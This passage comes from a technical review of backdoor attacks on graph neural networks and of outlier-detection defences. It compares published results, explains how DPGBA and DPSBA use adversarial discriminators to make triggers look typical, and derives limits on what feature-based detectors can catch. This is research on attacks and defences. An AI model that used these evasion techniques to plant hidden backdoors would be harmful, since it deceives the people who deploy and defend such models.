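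| Attack and dataset | Zhang and Dai | Yang and colleagues | Pan and Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA, Cora | 91.6% → 0% | 97.9% → 98.5% | 99.8% → 59.6% |
| GTA, PubMed | 88.1% → 0% | 94.5% → 94.9% | 97.4% → 40.0% |
| GTA, Flickr | 88.6% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| GTA, OGB-arxiv | 92.5% → 0% | 93.7% → 0% | 92.7% → 0% |
| UGBA, Cora | 95.1% → 0% | 94.1% → 57.4% | 99.6% → 0% |
| UGBA, PubMed | 92.5% → 0% | 91.8% → 52.3% | 99.5% → 23.5% |
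| UGBA, Flickr | 94.9% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 98.8% → 0% |
| UGBA, OGB-arxiv | 98.2% → 0% | 99.0% → 1.7% | 99.1% → 0% |

In all three papers, removal almost completely stopped both attacks on the large graphs, Flickr and OGB-arxiv. On Cora and PubMed, GTA survived removal in both 2026 papers, and in Yang and colleagues' experiments removal had no effect on it. Yang and colleagues nevertheless use GTA in their introduction as an example of an attack that outlier detection isolates, which their results support only on Flickr and OGB-arxiv.

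Yang and colleagues stopped GTA on OGB-arxiv with outlier removal, but clean accuracy fell from 62.7% to 38.9%. In the same test, Pan and Chen saw clean accuracy rise slightly, from 65.1% to 66.9%.

### What could explain the disagreement

The procedures differ most clearly in when the detector runs. Zhang and Dai use it both before training and at test time. Yang and colleagues remove outliers only before training, so every test trigger reaches the model. They say they do this to treat all defences alike. Pan and Chen do not say whether they remove outliers at test time.

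This difference could matter even if removal before training were perfect. The generator has learned to push nodes towards the target class in a stand-in classifier, and a large enough push might also work on a model that has never seen a trigger. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues found that when they deleted the nodes PRAETORIAN flagged and retrained the model normally, the average ASR over all their attacks and datasets was still 66%, although PRAETORIAN finds 91% of trigger nodes on average. The missed triggers could account for some of the remaining ASR. It is also hard to explain this way why removal before training was enough to stop GTA on the large graphs.

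Budgets could explain some of Pan and Chen's results, because on Cora and PubMed they used four times as many victims as the other two papers did. The next table compares the maximum number of trigger nodes in the training graph with the number of nodes that a 3% cut deletes. I calculated both from the dataset sizes and budgets.

| Dataset | Nodes deleted by a 3% cut | Trigger nodes at the usual budget | Trigger nodes at Pan and Chen's budget |
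|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 66–69 | 30 | 120 |
| PubMed | 477–488 | 120 | 480 |
| Flickr | 2,156 | 480 | 480 |
| OGB-arxiv | 4,115 | 1,695 | 1,695 |

Pan and Chen do not state their cut-off. If they used the usual 3%, their detector could have deleted at most 69 of the 120 trigger nodes on Cora. On PubMed, it would have needed an almost perfect ranking to delete all 480. On the two large graphs, it could have deleted every trigger node with a much less accurate ranking. These differences match the pattern in their GTA results.

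It doesn't match their result for UGBA on Cora, which fell to 0% at the same budget. The limit may matter less than it appears from the node counts, because Yang and colleagues found that GTA and UGBA often act on the victim through a single trigger node. In those cases, deleting that node disables the whole trigger. If this also happened on Cora, the detector needed to find only 40 nodes. Budgets cannot explain why removal failed for Yang and colleagues, who used the same numbers of victims as Zhang and Dai.

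Another possibility is that GTA's triggers were too extreme for the detector. The autoencoder may have learned to reproduce these very large outliers, in which case the highest scores, and the deletions, fell on ordinary nodes. Several details in Yang and colleagues' results are consistent with this:

- After outlier removal, GTA's ASR rose slightly on Cora and PubMed, while clean accuracy fell by more than three percentage points on both. This is what one would expect if the detector deleted useful nodes and kept the triggers.
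- UGBA showed the opposite pattern on the same two datasets. Its ASR fell and clean accuracy rose by one to two points, as if the detector had removed a good part of the triggers.
- Their version of GTA seems to have been unusually disruptive. On Cora it lowered clean accuracy from 83.6% to 75.9% before any defence, compared with a drop of 0.3 points in Zhang and Dai's experiments. Yang and colleagues tuned their attacks for strength, which may have produced larger feature values.

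I find this the most convincing explanation of why GTA survived in their experiments, but it is conjecture. Confirming it would require knowing how large the triggers' features were and how the detector scored them.

Pan and Chen's averages may also reflect detection that is all or nothing in each run. Each figure is the mean of five runs, and GTA's ASR after removal on PubMed was exactly 40.00%, which two runs at 100% and three at 0% would give. The 59.56% on Cora could likewise come from three runs at about 99% and two at 0%. Other combinations would give the same means, so this too is a guess. If it is right, the detector sometimes removes the whole attack and sometimes none of it, which can't be seen from an average ASR of 40%.

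The threshold may also differ. Zhang and Dai fix it at 3%, while Yang and colleagues tune each defence's settings on validation data without information about the triggers in the test graph. A defender tuning this way mainly sees how removal affects ordinary accuracy, and might remove too little. Testing the same triggers with both procedures would show how much of the disagreement comes from the procedures rather than the attacks.

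### SBA on Flickr: 0% or 90%

Pan and Chen did not test SBA, and the other two papers report very different results for it on one dataset, Flickr. Zhang and Dai measured an ASR of 0% for both versions of SBA without any defence. With the same budget, Yang and colleagues measured 90.0%, which outlier removal reduced only to 88.1%.

The two versions of SBA probably use different trigger features. Yang and colleagues say that their version assigns random features to the trigger nodes, and they do not mention matching the mean and standard deviation of the clean data. Their results on OGB-arxiv also suggest that their triggers were less typical. Outlier removal lowered SBA's ASR there from 47.3% to 24.2%, whereas in Zhang and Dai's experiments it lowered the ASR of SBA-Samp and SBA-Gen by only about one point each.

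The choice of target class might also contribute. Models classify fewer than half of Flickr's nodes correctly, and a poor classifier may predict some classes often and others rarely. A weak attack could therefore easily score 0% if the target class is rarely predicted, or score well if it is predicted often. But in Yang and colleagues' experiments, GTA and UGBA both fell to 0% on Flickr after outlier removal, which would be surprising if their model assigned most nodes to the target class anyway.

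If the 90% figure is right, a random-feature trigger made without a trained generator can be both strong and hard to remove on at least one dataset. Similarity pruning did not help either, leaving the ASR at 89.4%.

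## In-distribution triggers and how they are made typical

Until 2024, attacks on node classification had either typical triggers, like SBA's, or strong ones, like GTA's and UGBA's. Zhang and Dai designed DPGBA (Distribution Preserving Graph Backdoor Attack) to produce triggers that are both. Like GTA and UGBA, it trains a generator. It also trains a second network to tell triggers from clean nodes, and penalizes the generator when that network succeeds. In the main results of all three papers that tested DPGBA, outlier removal lowered its ASR by less than three percentage points.

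### From a threshold to a trainable objective

Formally, DPGBA solves a constrained problem. The generator has to make the stand-in classifier assign triggered nodes to the target class, and every trigger $g_i$ has to satisfy $f_o(g_i) < \tau$, the working definition of in-distribution. This threshold is awkward to train against, because the detector $f_o$ learns from the poisoned graph, so any change to the triggers also changes the detector. DPGBA replaces the threshold with a penalty:

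$$\min_{\theta_g}\,\max_{\theta_d}\;\; \mathcal{L}_T + \lambda_D\,\mathcal{L}_D + \lambda_E\,\mathcal{L}_E$$

$\theta_g$ and $\theta_d$ are the parameters of the generator and of the second network, called the discriminator. $\mathcal{L}_T$ is low when the stand-in classifier assigns triggered nodes to the target class. $\mathcal{L}_D$ is high when the discriminator separates triggers from clean nodes. $\mathcal{L}_E$ restores some of the strength that typical triggers lose. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_E$ set how much $\mathcal{L}_D$ and $\mathcal{L}_E$ count.

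Neither $f_o$ nor $\tau$ appears in this objective. A penalty discourages unusual triggers but doesn't guarantee that any particular trigger scores below the threshold, so Zhang and Dai had to use DOMINANT afterwards to check whether the triggers passed.

### The game between generator and discriminator

The discriminator $f_d$ outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that an input is a clean node. The term that both networks act on is

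$$\mathcal{L}_D = \sum_{v \in V_s} \log f_d(v) + \sum_{g \in T} \log\big(1 - f_d(g)\big)$$

where $V_s$ is a selection of clean nodes and $T$ is the set of triggers. Take one clean node and one trigger. If the discriminator gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is about −0.21. If it gives both 0.5, the sum is about −1.39. Training the discriminator raises the sum, and training the generator lowers it. Generative adversarial networks, best known for producing realistic images, use the same arrangement.

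For example, suppose nodes can have only two feature patterns, A and B, and 80% of clean nodes have A. At first, the generator produces A for only 20% of its triggers. With equal numbers of clean nodes and triggers, the best possible discriminator gives A a score of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8 and B a score of 0.2. The generator can lower $\mathcal{L}_D$ by producing A more often. Once 80% of its triggers have A, the best discriminator gives both patterns 0.5 and can't distinguish triggers from clean nodes. If the generator then produced only A, only clean nodes would have B, and $\mathcal{L}_D$ would rise again.

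Generators trained this way often cover only part of the distribution they imitate, although in theory the game rewards matching all of it rather than only its most common pattern.

This penalty is broader than UGBA's similarity term, because a discriminator can learn to use any difference between triggers and clean nodes, including the size of their features.

### Why the discriminator trains on representative nodes

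Real datasets contain natural outliers. If the discriminator learned to accept these nodes as clean, the generator could imitate them, which would help the attack because unusual features can move a victim's representation further. The resulting triggers would pass the discriminator, but DOMINANT would delete them along with the natural outliers.

To prevent this, Zhang and Dai first train DOMINANT on the clean graph and exclude nodes with high reconstruction errors from the discriminator's examples. They describe the remaining nodes in the main text as having errors close to the average, but the rule in their appendix sets only an upper limit, so nodes with very low errors also remain.

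Even a generator that matched all clean nodes perfectly would lose about 3% of its trigger nodes to a cut that removes 3% of clean nodes. If those losses were independent, about 9% of three-node triggers would lose at least one node. Imitating only nodes with low errors should reduce both figures, but Zhang and Dai report no experiment with a discriminator trained on all nodes, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

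Because of this selection, DOMINANT is used both to make the triggers and to test them. The generator never trains against DOMINANT's score for a trigger, but it imitates nodes that DOMINANT reconstructed well. A low score from DOMINANT is therefore weaker evidence that a trigger is typical than a low score from a detector that the attack did not use.

### Which distribution the triggers match

Zhang and Dai describe the constraint as keeping the triggers' features within the distribution, which suggests the marginal distribution. But their discriminator is a two-layer graph convolutional network (GCN), which combines features along edges, and they do not specify which edges it receives for a trigger.

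The edges the discriminator receives determine what "typical" means for these triggers. Without any edges, it could judge only whether a trigger node's features are common. With the edges inside the trigger, it could also reject a group of nodes whose features rarely occur together. It could detect a mismatch between a trigger and the node it is attached to, and so push the generator towards features that are probable given that neighbour, only if it also received the edges to the victim. The generator computes each trigger from the victim's own feature vector, so it has the information needed to match the victim, but training pushes it to do so only if some term in the objective rewards a match. The published description doesn't settle whether the constraint is purely marginal.

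A trigger that a detector scores as typical can also have feature values that no real node could have. The generator's last step is a linear layer, which outputs arbitrary real numbers. Zhang and Dai round the trigger's edges to 0 or 1 but describe no such step for its features. If the attacker doesn't round the features, a defender with Cora's original binary data could look for values other than 0 or 1 and might find the triggers without an anomaly detector. This check would be useless on OGB-arxiv, where ordinary features are averages and so aren't limited to 0 and 1.

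### Why typical triggers were weaker at first

Zhang and Dai found that when they added only the discriminator, the attack succeeded less often than GTA and UGBA. They claim this is because models learn outlier triggers more easily. A typical trigger could be weaker in at least two ways.

One constraint is the limit on feature size. As in the earlier averaging example, trigger nodes with ordinary values can shift a victim's average only a little, however many the attacker adds. A typical trigger must therefore change many features moderately.

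Measurements by Yang and colleagues are consistent with this. On Cora without a defence, DPGBA's ASR was 74.8% with one trigger node, 92.4% with three and 97.3% with five. Clean accuracy fell from 83.0% to 79.3% as the triggers grew from one node to five. They also tested versions of UGBA and DPGBA that used a single trigger node and victims already in the target class. With ten victims, UGBA's ASR was 92.2% and DPGBA's was 53.7%. The two attacks also choose their victims differently, so feature size may not explain the whole gap.

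Contradictory training labels can also make a typical trigger harder to learn. An outlier trigger occurs only beside victims, so every labeled node next to it has the target-class label. A typical trigger resembles many clean nodes, whose neighbours may have other labels. Suppose 50 labeled papers have a neighbour with features like the trigger's, and ten of them are victims. If the other 40 belong to other classes, their labels outnumber the target-class labels four to one, and the model has to find a narrower pattern that separates the victims. If the other 40 belong to the target class, all 50 labels agree. This suggests that typical triggers are easiest to learn when they resemble normal neighbours of target-class nodes, though none of the experiments isolates this effect.

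### How DPGBA restores the strength

The term $\mathcal{L}_E$ has two parts and acts on the victims' embeddings. An embedding here is the stand-in classifier's representation of a node after message passing, just before it computes class probabilities.

One part rewards the generator when different triggered nodes have similar embeddings. A physics paper and a biology paper contain different words, so their embeddings can become similar only if the triggers outweigh much of the papers' own content. The classifier can then associate one pattern with the target class instead of a separate pattern for each kind of victim node.

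The other part moves those embeddings towards real nodes of the target class and away from nodes of other classes. For each pair of a triggered node and a target-class node, it computes

$$-\log \frac{S_t}{S_t + \sum_k S_k}$$

where $S_t$ is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings and each $S_k$ is the triggered node's similarity to a node from another class. If $S_t$ is 0.6 and the other similarities add up to 0.6, the loss is 0.69. If $S_t$ rises to 0.8 and the others fall to a total of 0.2, the loss drops to 0.22.

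This second part relies on patterns that a classifier learns from legitimate data. That may help explain why even a model trained on a clean Cora graph responded to some in-distribution triggers.

DPGBA also changes $\mathcal{L}_T$, the term for attack success, by giving each node the weight $e^{-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the stand-in classifier currently gives the target class. The weight falls from 0.90 at $p = 0.1$ to 0.41 at $p = 0.9$. This is meant to make the generator improve on nodes where the attack still fails, so that its triggers work on a wider range of unseen nodes.

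The discriminator constrains only the triggers. Nothing in the objective keeps a victim's embedding typical of the victim's true class, and $\mathcal{L}_E$ pushes the embedding towards another class.

### Outlier removal in three studies

All three papers that tested outlier removal on GTA and UGBA also tested it on DPGBA. The table gives the ASR before and after removal. Zhang and Dai's figures are averages over three architectures.

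| Dataset | Zhang and Dai | Yang and colleagues | Pan and Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 96.7% → 93.9% | 94.4% → 94.2% | 96.6% → 94.1% |
| PubMed | 92.6% → 91.8% | 95.2% → 92.8% | 99.0% → 99.6% |
| Flickr | 96.4% → 94.8% | 91.7% → 90.1% | 100.0% → 99.3% |
| OGB-arxiv | 95.1% → 92.4% | 92.3% → 94.0% | 96.8% → 96.9% |

The same papers reported sharply different results for GTA and UGBA on Cora and PubMed. Differences in procedure could explain some of this, because they matter much more when a detector catches some triggers and misses others than when it misses nearly all of them, as seems to have happened with DPGBA.

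The small increases on PubMed and OGB-arxiv are not surprising either, because the ASR can move slightly up or down if a detector deletes mostly ordinary nodes.

Yang and colleagues removed outliers only before training, so their results show that the triggers can plant the backdoor despite the detector. Zhang and Dai also ran the detector at test time, and their results are the clearest evidence that the triggers pass it both times. The later papers may have used the public code for DPGBA, and all three papers used the same four datasets. Their agreement makes a mistake in one experiment unlikely, but it doesn't show that the result extends to other kinds of graph.

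The papers differ more on how well the attack preserves clean accuracy. In Zhang and Dai's experiments, it fell by at most 0.3 percentage points on any dataset. Yang and colleagues found that it fell from 83.7% to 80.7% on Cora and from 85.2% to 83.4% on PubMed, with no loss on the two large graphs. A defender would have trouble using a drop in accuracy as a warning sign, because they would need a clean copy of the data to know what the accuracy should have been.

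The constraint adds little computing time to the attack. On OGB-arxiv, training took 60.6 seconds for DPGBA, compared with 41.8 for UGBA and 37.7 for GTA.

### Tests with other detectors

Zhang and Dai then replaced DOMINANT with each of the five related detectors described earlier. The table shows DPGBA's ASR after each one.

| Dataset | No detector | DOMINANT | DONE | AdONE | AnomalyDAE | GAAN | CONAD |
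|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 97.7% | 94.4% | 94.3% | 95.7% | 96.4% | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| PubMed | 92.3% | 91.2% | 90.9% | 92.0% | 91.7% | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Flickr | 98.8% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 98.0% | 97.4% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| OGB-arxiv | 95.6% | 93.2% | 94.4% | 93.4% | 95.1% | 94.9% | 94.7% |

No detector lowered the ASR by more than 3.4 percentage points. This partly addresses the concern about DOMINANT's role in choosing the nodes to imitate, since the other five detectors had no part in that choice and did no better. But all six use reconstruction error, so the results are weak evidence about detectors that work differently.

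The experiment also lacks a control, because Zhang and Dai report no results for GTA or UGBA against the other five detectors. DOMINANT removed outlier triggers at these settings, and the others may have too. Without that comparison, a high ASR against them could mean either that DPGBA's triggers are typical or that the detector was ineffective.

A plot of reconstruction errors on Flickr and OGB-arxiv gives more direct evidence, with the errors of DPGBA's triggers close to the mean error of clean nodes. To catch a trigger with an average error, a defender would have to delete about half of the clean nodes, assuming their errors are spread evenly around the mean. If the triggers had only just passed the 3% cut, deleting 5% or 10% of nodes could have caught them. Zhang and Dai do not show the same plot for Cora or PubMed.

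### What happens without each part

Zhang and Dai removed parts of the objective and repeated the attack on PubMed and OGB-arxiv, retuning each version for a fair comparison.

Without the discriminator's penalty, DOMINANT eliminated almost all of the triggers, even though the attack still used $\mathcal{L}_E$, which moves victims towards the target class. Making victims resemble target-class nodes is therefore not enough to keep the triggers typical, and they need the penalty to get past the detector.

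Without $\mathcal{L}_E$, the attack was weaker both with and without outlier removal, which supports the claim that typical triggers need an additional term to be effective. Because the experiment removed the whole term, it does not show whether the gain comes from making victims resemble each other or from making them resemble the target class. The version with neither the penalty nor $\mathcal{L}_E$ produced outliers again, as GTA does.

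### DPSBA: typical triggers for whole graphs

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Yet Effective*, applied the idea to graph classification, where a model labels entire graphs, for example classifying molecules as toxic or non-toxic. Their attack, DPSBA (Distribution-Preserving Stealthy Backdoor Attack), changes 5% of the training graphs. In each one, it replaces four nodes and their edges with a trigger instead of attaching new nodes.

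In graph classification, a trigger has to change the model's representation of the whole graph. Four nodes make up a quarter of a 16-atom molecule but only a tenth of a 40-node protein graph. Wang and colleagues argue that triggers are therefore harder to keep typical than in node classification, and they identify two sources of anomaly in earlier attacks.

Structural anomalies come from inserting subgraphs with unusual patterns of edges. The Motif attack uses small patterns that are rare in the data, which makes it strong but easy to detect. A variant, Motif-S, uses more common patterns and is harder to detect but much weaker. Label-related anomalies arise when the attacker gives a graph a false label, so its contents no longer match its class. When Wang and colleagues modified existing attacks to keep the true labels, the attacks became harder to detect but less successful.

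DPSBA addresses the second problem with a clean-label design. It changes only graphs that already belong to the target class and keeps their labels, so a defender who checks labels would find nothing wrong. However, a model can classify such graphs correctly from their ordinary contents, which makes it less likely to learn the trigger. DPSBA therefore picks the graphs that a stand-in classifier labels with the least confidence, where the trigger adds more information.

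To address the structural problem, DPSBA trains two discriminators against its generators, a GCN to detect unusual structure and a network without message passing to detect unusual features. This makes the constraints on structure and features more explicit than in DPGBA, whose single discriminator might not respond to edges.

The formal constraint differs too. Wang and colleagues require that adding a trigger change a graph's anomaly score by no more than a set amount,

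$$\text{diff}\big(f_o(G_{\text{trigger}}),\, f_o(G)\big) \le \epsilon$$

where $f_o$ is a detector trained on clean graphs. A graph that was unusual from the start can satisfy this even if its score is high, whereas DPGBA's threshold would rule it out.

### How detectable DPSBA is

Wang and colleagues measured detection mainly with SIGNET, an anomaly detector for whole graphs. The figures below are for a GCN classifier.

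| Dataset | | GTA | Motif | Motif-S | DPSBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS_full | ASR | 73.2% | 70.9% | 48.6% | 73.9% |
| | AUC | 78.2% | 79.2% | 64.7% | 60.1% |
| AIDS | ASR | 93.2% | 92.7% | 56.1% | 94.8% |
| | AUC | 99.3% | 99.7% | 89.4% | 72.7% |
| FRANKENSTEIN | ASR | 99.4% | 80.6% | 59.2% | 98.4% |
| | AUC | 100.0% | 89.6% | 69.2% | 69.0% |
| ENZYMES | ASR | 95.3% | 21.7% | 15.2% | 96.7% |
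| | AUC | 71.2% | 71.4% | 66.2% | 66.1% |

Across four datasets and three architectures, DPSBA's triggers were usually harder to detect than those of the other five attacks, with the lowest AUC in 11 of 12 comparisons. They were often still detectable to some degree, with AUCs ranging from 41.2% to 77.2%. On AIDS, for example, SIGNET ranked a random poisoned graph above a random clean one 73% of the time.

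Results from two other detectors, OCGIN and GLocalKD, vary even more. OCGIN's AUC was 55.2% on PROTEINS_full, 72.1% on FRANKENSTEIN and 86.5% on AIDS, and the last figure is hard to reconcile with the claim by Wang and colleagues that DPSBA's detection scores are consistently low. GLocalKD's AUC was 50.2%, 46.6% and 31.5% on the same datasets. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a failure to detect the triggers, but 31.5% on AIDS is well below chance, so poisoned graphs usually scored as more normal than clean ones. A defender who reversed the ranking would have an AUC of 68.5%. To benefit from this pattern, the defender would have to know in advance that the triggers were unusually normal, or flag scores that are extreme in either direction.

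In another experiment on AIDS, Wang and colleagues deleted the 5% of training graphs that SIGNET scored highest. By their account, this removed most of the poisoned graphs, but DPSBA's ASR hardly changed because the few that remained were enough to plant the backdoor. A high ASR after outlier removal therefore doesn't prove that a detector missed the triggers, and anyone testing a defence should also count the poisoned graphs it removed.

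Making triggers typical reduces DPSBA's attack success more than DPGBA's. When Wang and colleagues trained DPSBA without the discriminators, its ASR rose from 73.9% to 90.9% on PROTEINS_full and from 94.8% to 99.5% on AIDS, while SIGNET's AUC rose from 60.1% to 90.2% and from 72.7% to 93.7%, respectively. DPGBA's ASR changed little when Zhang and Dai removed its penalty. One possible reason is that DPGBA has $\mathcal{L}_E$ to offset the loss in attack success, whereas DPSBA's generators train only on attack success and the discriminators' penalties.

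## Why feature-anomaly detectors miss in-distribution triggers

DPGBA's triggers passed all six detectors that Zhang and Dai tried, and the settings of any one detector don't fully explain why. When trigger nodes and clean nodes have similar features, no test of a single node's features can separate them well, and adversarial training makes the features more similar. Ordinary graphs also contain genuine nodes with unusual features, and these make up most of the nodes a detector deletes. The anomaly score flags only high errors, so a node with an unusually low error passes. The score also does not use labels, although a backdoor is an association between a trigger and a label.

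### The limit on tests of a single node's features

Any test that either flags a node or doesn't, based on that node's feature vector alone, is defined by the set $F$ of feature vectors it flags. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a clean node has feature vector $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that a trigger node has it. The false-alarm rate $P(F)$ is the sum of $p(x)$ over the vectors in $F$, and the detection rate $Q(F)$ is the sum of $q(x)$ over the same vectors.

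The total variation distance $\delta$ between the two distributions adds up the excess for every vector that is more common among triggers:

$$\delta = \sum_{x:\,q(x)>p(x)} \big(q(x)-p(x)\big)$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no vector occurs in both. For any test,

$$Q(F)-P(F)=\sum_{x\in F}\big(q(x)-p(x)\big)\;\le\sum_{x\in F,\;q(x)>p(x)}\big(q(x)-p(x)\big)\;\le\;\delta$$

The first inequality holds because it drops only terms that are zero or negative, and the second because it adds only positive terms. The detection rate can therefore exceed the false-alarm rate by at most $\delta$. For continuous features, integrals replace the sums.

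At a distance of $\delta = 0.05$, a test with 3% false alarms catches at most 8% of trigger nodes. The same inequality limits the AUC to at most $\tfrac12+\delta-\tfrac{\delta^2}{2}$, a formula that *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) uses for telling machine-written text from human writing.

| Distance $\delta$ | Highest possible detection rate at 3% false alarms | Highest possible AUC |
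|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8% | 54.9% |
| 0.2 | 23% | 68.0% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 87.5% |
| 0.87 | 90% | 99.2% |

In *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples*, Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2022) apply this kind of limit to a different problem, guessing whether a record was in a generative model's training data. They describe their limit as tight, meaning that some pairs of distributions reach it. A test for triggers would reach the limit if 5% of triggers had vectors that no clean node has, and the test flagged those vectors along with some that were equally common among triggers and clean nodes.

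For most pairs of distributions, even the best detector falls short of this limit. Suppose nodes have only two feature patterns, A and B, and A occurs in 80% of clean nodes and 75% of trigger nodes. The distance between the two distributions is 0.05. Flagging every node with B catches 25% of trigger nodes but also flags 20% of clean nodes. To keep false alarms at 3%, the defender can flag only 15% of the nodes with B, chosen at random, which catches 3.75% of trigger nodes, compared with the limit of 8%.

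DOMINANT also uses edges and neighbours' features, so it isn't a test of one node's features alone. The proof still works if $x$ stands for everything the test uses about a node, but $\delta$ then has to cover all of that information. Adding information never reduces the distance and may increase it a lot. However, DOMINANT reduces all its information to one number, and outlier removal uses only whether that number is above a threshold. A difference between triggers and clean nodes therefore helps the defender only if it remains after both steps.

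### How adversarial training reduces the distance

DPGBA's discriminator penalty comes from the generative adversarial networks that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced. Their analysis connects the penalty to the distance between the two distributions. In their version, the discriminator $D$ maximizes

$$V(D)=\sum_x \Big[p(x)\log D(x)+q(x)\log\big(1-D(x)\big)\Big]$$

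For each $x$, the expression in brackets is largest when $D(x)=p(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$. Let $m(x)$ be the average of $p(x)$ and $q(x)$, so that this ratio equals $p(x)/2m(x)$. Substituting it gives the highest value that any discriminator can reach:

$$V_{\max}=-\log 4+\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{m(x)}+\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{m(x)}=-\log 4+2\,\text{JSD}$$

Each of the two sums is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Their average is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are identical. A generator that lowers $V_{\max}$ therefore lowers the JSD.

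One more step connects the JSD to $\delta$. Pinsker's inequality states that the total variation distance between two distributions is at most the square root of half their Kullback–Leibler divergence. Because $m$ lies halfway between $p$ and $q$, its distance from each is $\delta/2$. Squaring the inequality for both and averaging gives $\delta^2/4\le\text{JSD}/2$, or

$$\delta\le\sqrt{2\,\text{JSD}}$$

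For example, if 80% of clean nodes and 20% of triggers have pattern A, the JSD is 0.193. The inequality then limits the distance to at most 0.62, and the actual distance is 0.60.

Because of the square root, even a small remaining divergence allows a much larger distance. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.05, the generator has to bring $V_{\max}$ within 0.0025 of its minimum of about −1.386. If $V_{\max}$ stays 0.01 above the minimum, the distance could be as large as 0.1, and the limit at 3% false alarms rises from 8% to 13%.

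The result also depends on conditions that real training doesn't meet. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the generator's distribution converges to the data's if both networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and each update improves the generator's distribution directly. They acknowledge that in practice they train a network that can represent only some distributions, without these guarantees. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (2020) states the link to the JSD for a discriminator chosen from all real-valued functions, and *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (2018) describes practical algorithms as attempts to learn that ideal discriminator. A weaker discriminator reaches a value below $V_{\max}$, so it underestimates the distance. An output of 0.5 for every node could therefore mean either that the triggers are typical or that the discriminator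 is poor.

DPGBA departs from the theory in another way, because its generator also trains for attack success. Near a perfect match, the JSD grows roughly with the square of the mismatch, while the gain in attack success can grow linearly. Suppose a mismatch of size $\epsilon$ adds $10\epsilon^2$ to the penalty and improves the attack by $\epsilon$. The best mismatch for the generator is then $\epsilon=0.05$. A penalty ten times as large lowers this to 0.005, but no finite penalty removes the mismatch completely while it still improves the attack.

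The discriminator's clean examples also differ from the full set of clean nodes. On PubMed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv, Zhang and Dai keep only nodes whose reconstruction error is below the mean plus one hundredth of a standard deviation. If errors are spread evenly around the mean, this excludes about half of the clean nodes. A generator that matched the remaining half perfectly would still be about 0.5 away from the full clean distribution, measured on the information that determines the error.

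The limit for that distance is a 53% detection rate at 3% false alarms, but here the limit would be 6%, because any given kind of node would be at most twice as common among triggers as among clean nodes. To reach 6%, a test would have to flag nodes with below-average errors. Removing the 3% of nodes with the highest errors would catch no triggers, as long as the detector scored nodes the same way it did when the attacker selected the examples.

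Because so many of its conditions are unmet, the theory can't guarantee that DPGBA's triggers are close to clean nodes, and the actual distance remains unknown. The theory does explain the direction in which the penalty pushes the triggers. The evidence that this push matters is experimental. When Zhang and Dai removed the penalty, DOMINANT eliminated almost all of the triggers.

### Natural outliers use up the deletions

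Zhang and Dai point out that benchmark datasets already contain outliers. Detectors delete extreme triggers ahead of these natural outliers because the triggers rank as more anomalous, but typical triggers do not rank high enough to be deleted.

PubMed's training graph has about 15,774 clean papers, and the usual attack adds 120 trigger nodes, three for each of 40 victims. Deleting the top-ranked 3% of these 15,894 nodes removes 477. Even if a perfect ranking put all 120 trigger nodes among them, the other 357 would be genuine papers. Precision, the share of deleted nodes that belong to triggers, would be only 25%.

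If the detector instead ranks trigger nodes like clean papers, they make up about 0.75% of the deleted nodes, the same as their share of the graph. The 477 deletions then include about 3.6 trigger nodes, so about 36 of the 40 victims keep a complete trigger. If the distance were 0.05 and the test reached the 8% limit, the defender would delete about ten trigger nodes, leaving at least 30 complete triggers.

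At 3%, wrong deletions generally do little harm to accuracy. Removing outliers from the clean PubMed graph lowered the average accuracy Zhang and Dai reported only from 85.1% to 85.0%. But low precision still matters, because wrong deletions soon become harmful if the defender lowers the threshold to catch more triggers.

Suppose the errors of DPGBA's triggers on PubMed are close to the clean mean, as they were on Flickr and OGB-arxiv, and clean errors are spread evenly around that mean. The table shows what a detector would delete at different thresholds.

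| Threshold and position of the triggers | Clean papers deleted | Trigger nodes deleted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3%, perfect ranking | 357 | 120 | 25% |
| Top 3%, triggers ranked like clean papers | about 473 | about 3.6 | 0.75% |
| Mean error, half of the triggers above it | about 7,887 | about 60 | 0.75% |
| Just below the mean, all triggers above it | slightly over 7,887 | 120 | about 1.5% |

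A threshold at the mean would also remove most of the citations. About 28,400 of PubMed's 44,338 edges join two papers in the training graph. An edge remains only if both of its papers do, so deleting half the papers at random would leave about 7,100 edges and reduce the average paper's links from 3.6 to 1.8. Real deletions wouldn't be random, so these numbers are approximate. At test time, the same threshold would delete about half of the papers the model is supposed to classify.

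A defender could look for a gap in the scores and delete everything above it, instead of deleting a fixed share. This works better when the triggers form a separate group, as extreme ones may, and it would spare the 357 genuine papers. Typical triggers leave no gap because their scores lie among those of thousands of clean papers. The highest scores belong mostly to natural outliers.

### Unusually low errors pass

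Outlier removal deletes nodes only for having high errors. DPGBA's selection rule suits this criterion because it excludes clean nodes with high errors from the discriminator's examples but does not exclude those with low errors.

Deleting nodes at both ends of the ranking helps only if triggers are concentrated at the low end. If triggers match the half of the clean nodes with below-average errors, deleting the lowest 3% would catch about 6% of trigger nodes, or about seven of the 120 on PubMed. It could catch even fewer if the triggers' errors are close to the mean, as on Flickr and OGB-arxiv.

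A different kind of reconstruction makes low reconstruction error a much more useful signal. Yang and colleagues hide a node's features, have an autoencoder predict them from the node's surroundings, and treat an unusually accurate prediction as suspicious. Using only this one of its two scores, their defence found every DPGBA trigger node on PubMed and flagged no other nodes.

This result doesn't show that reversing DOMINANT's ranking would work. DOMINANT's encoder receives the node's own features, so its error partly measures how well those features fit into a short code. When the features are hidden, the error measures how well the node's surroundings predict them. A trigger node can therefore have an average error in DOMINANT but a very low error when its features are hidden.

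### The score leaves out labels

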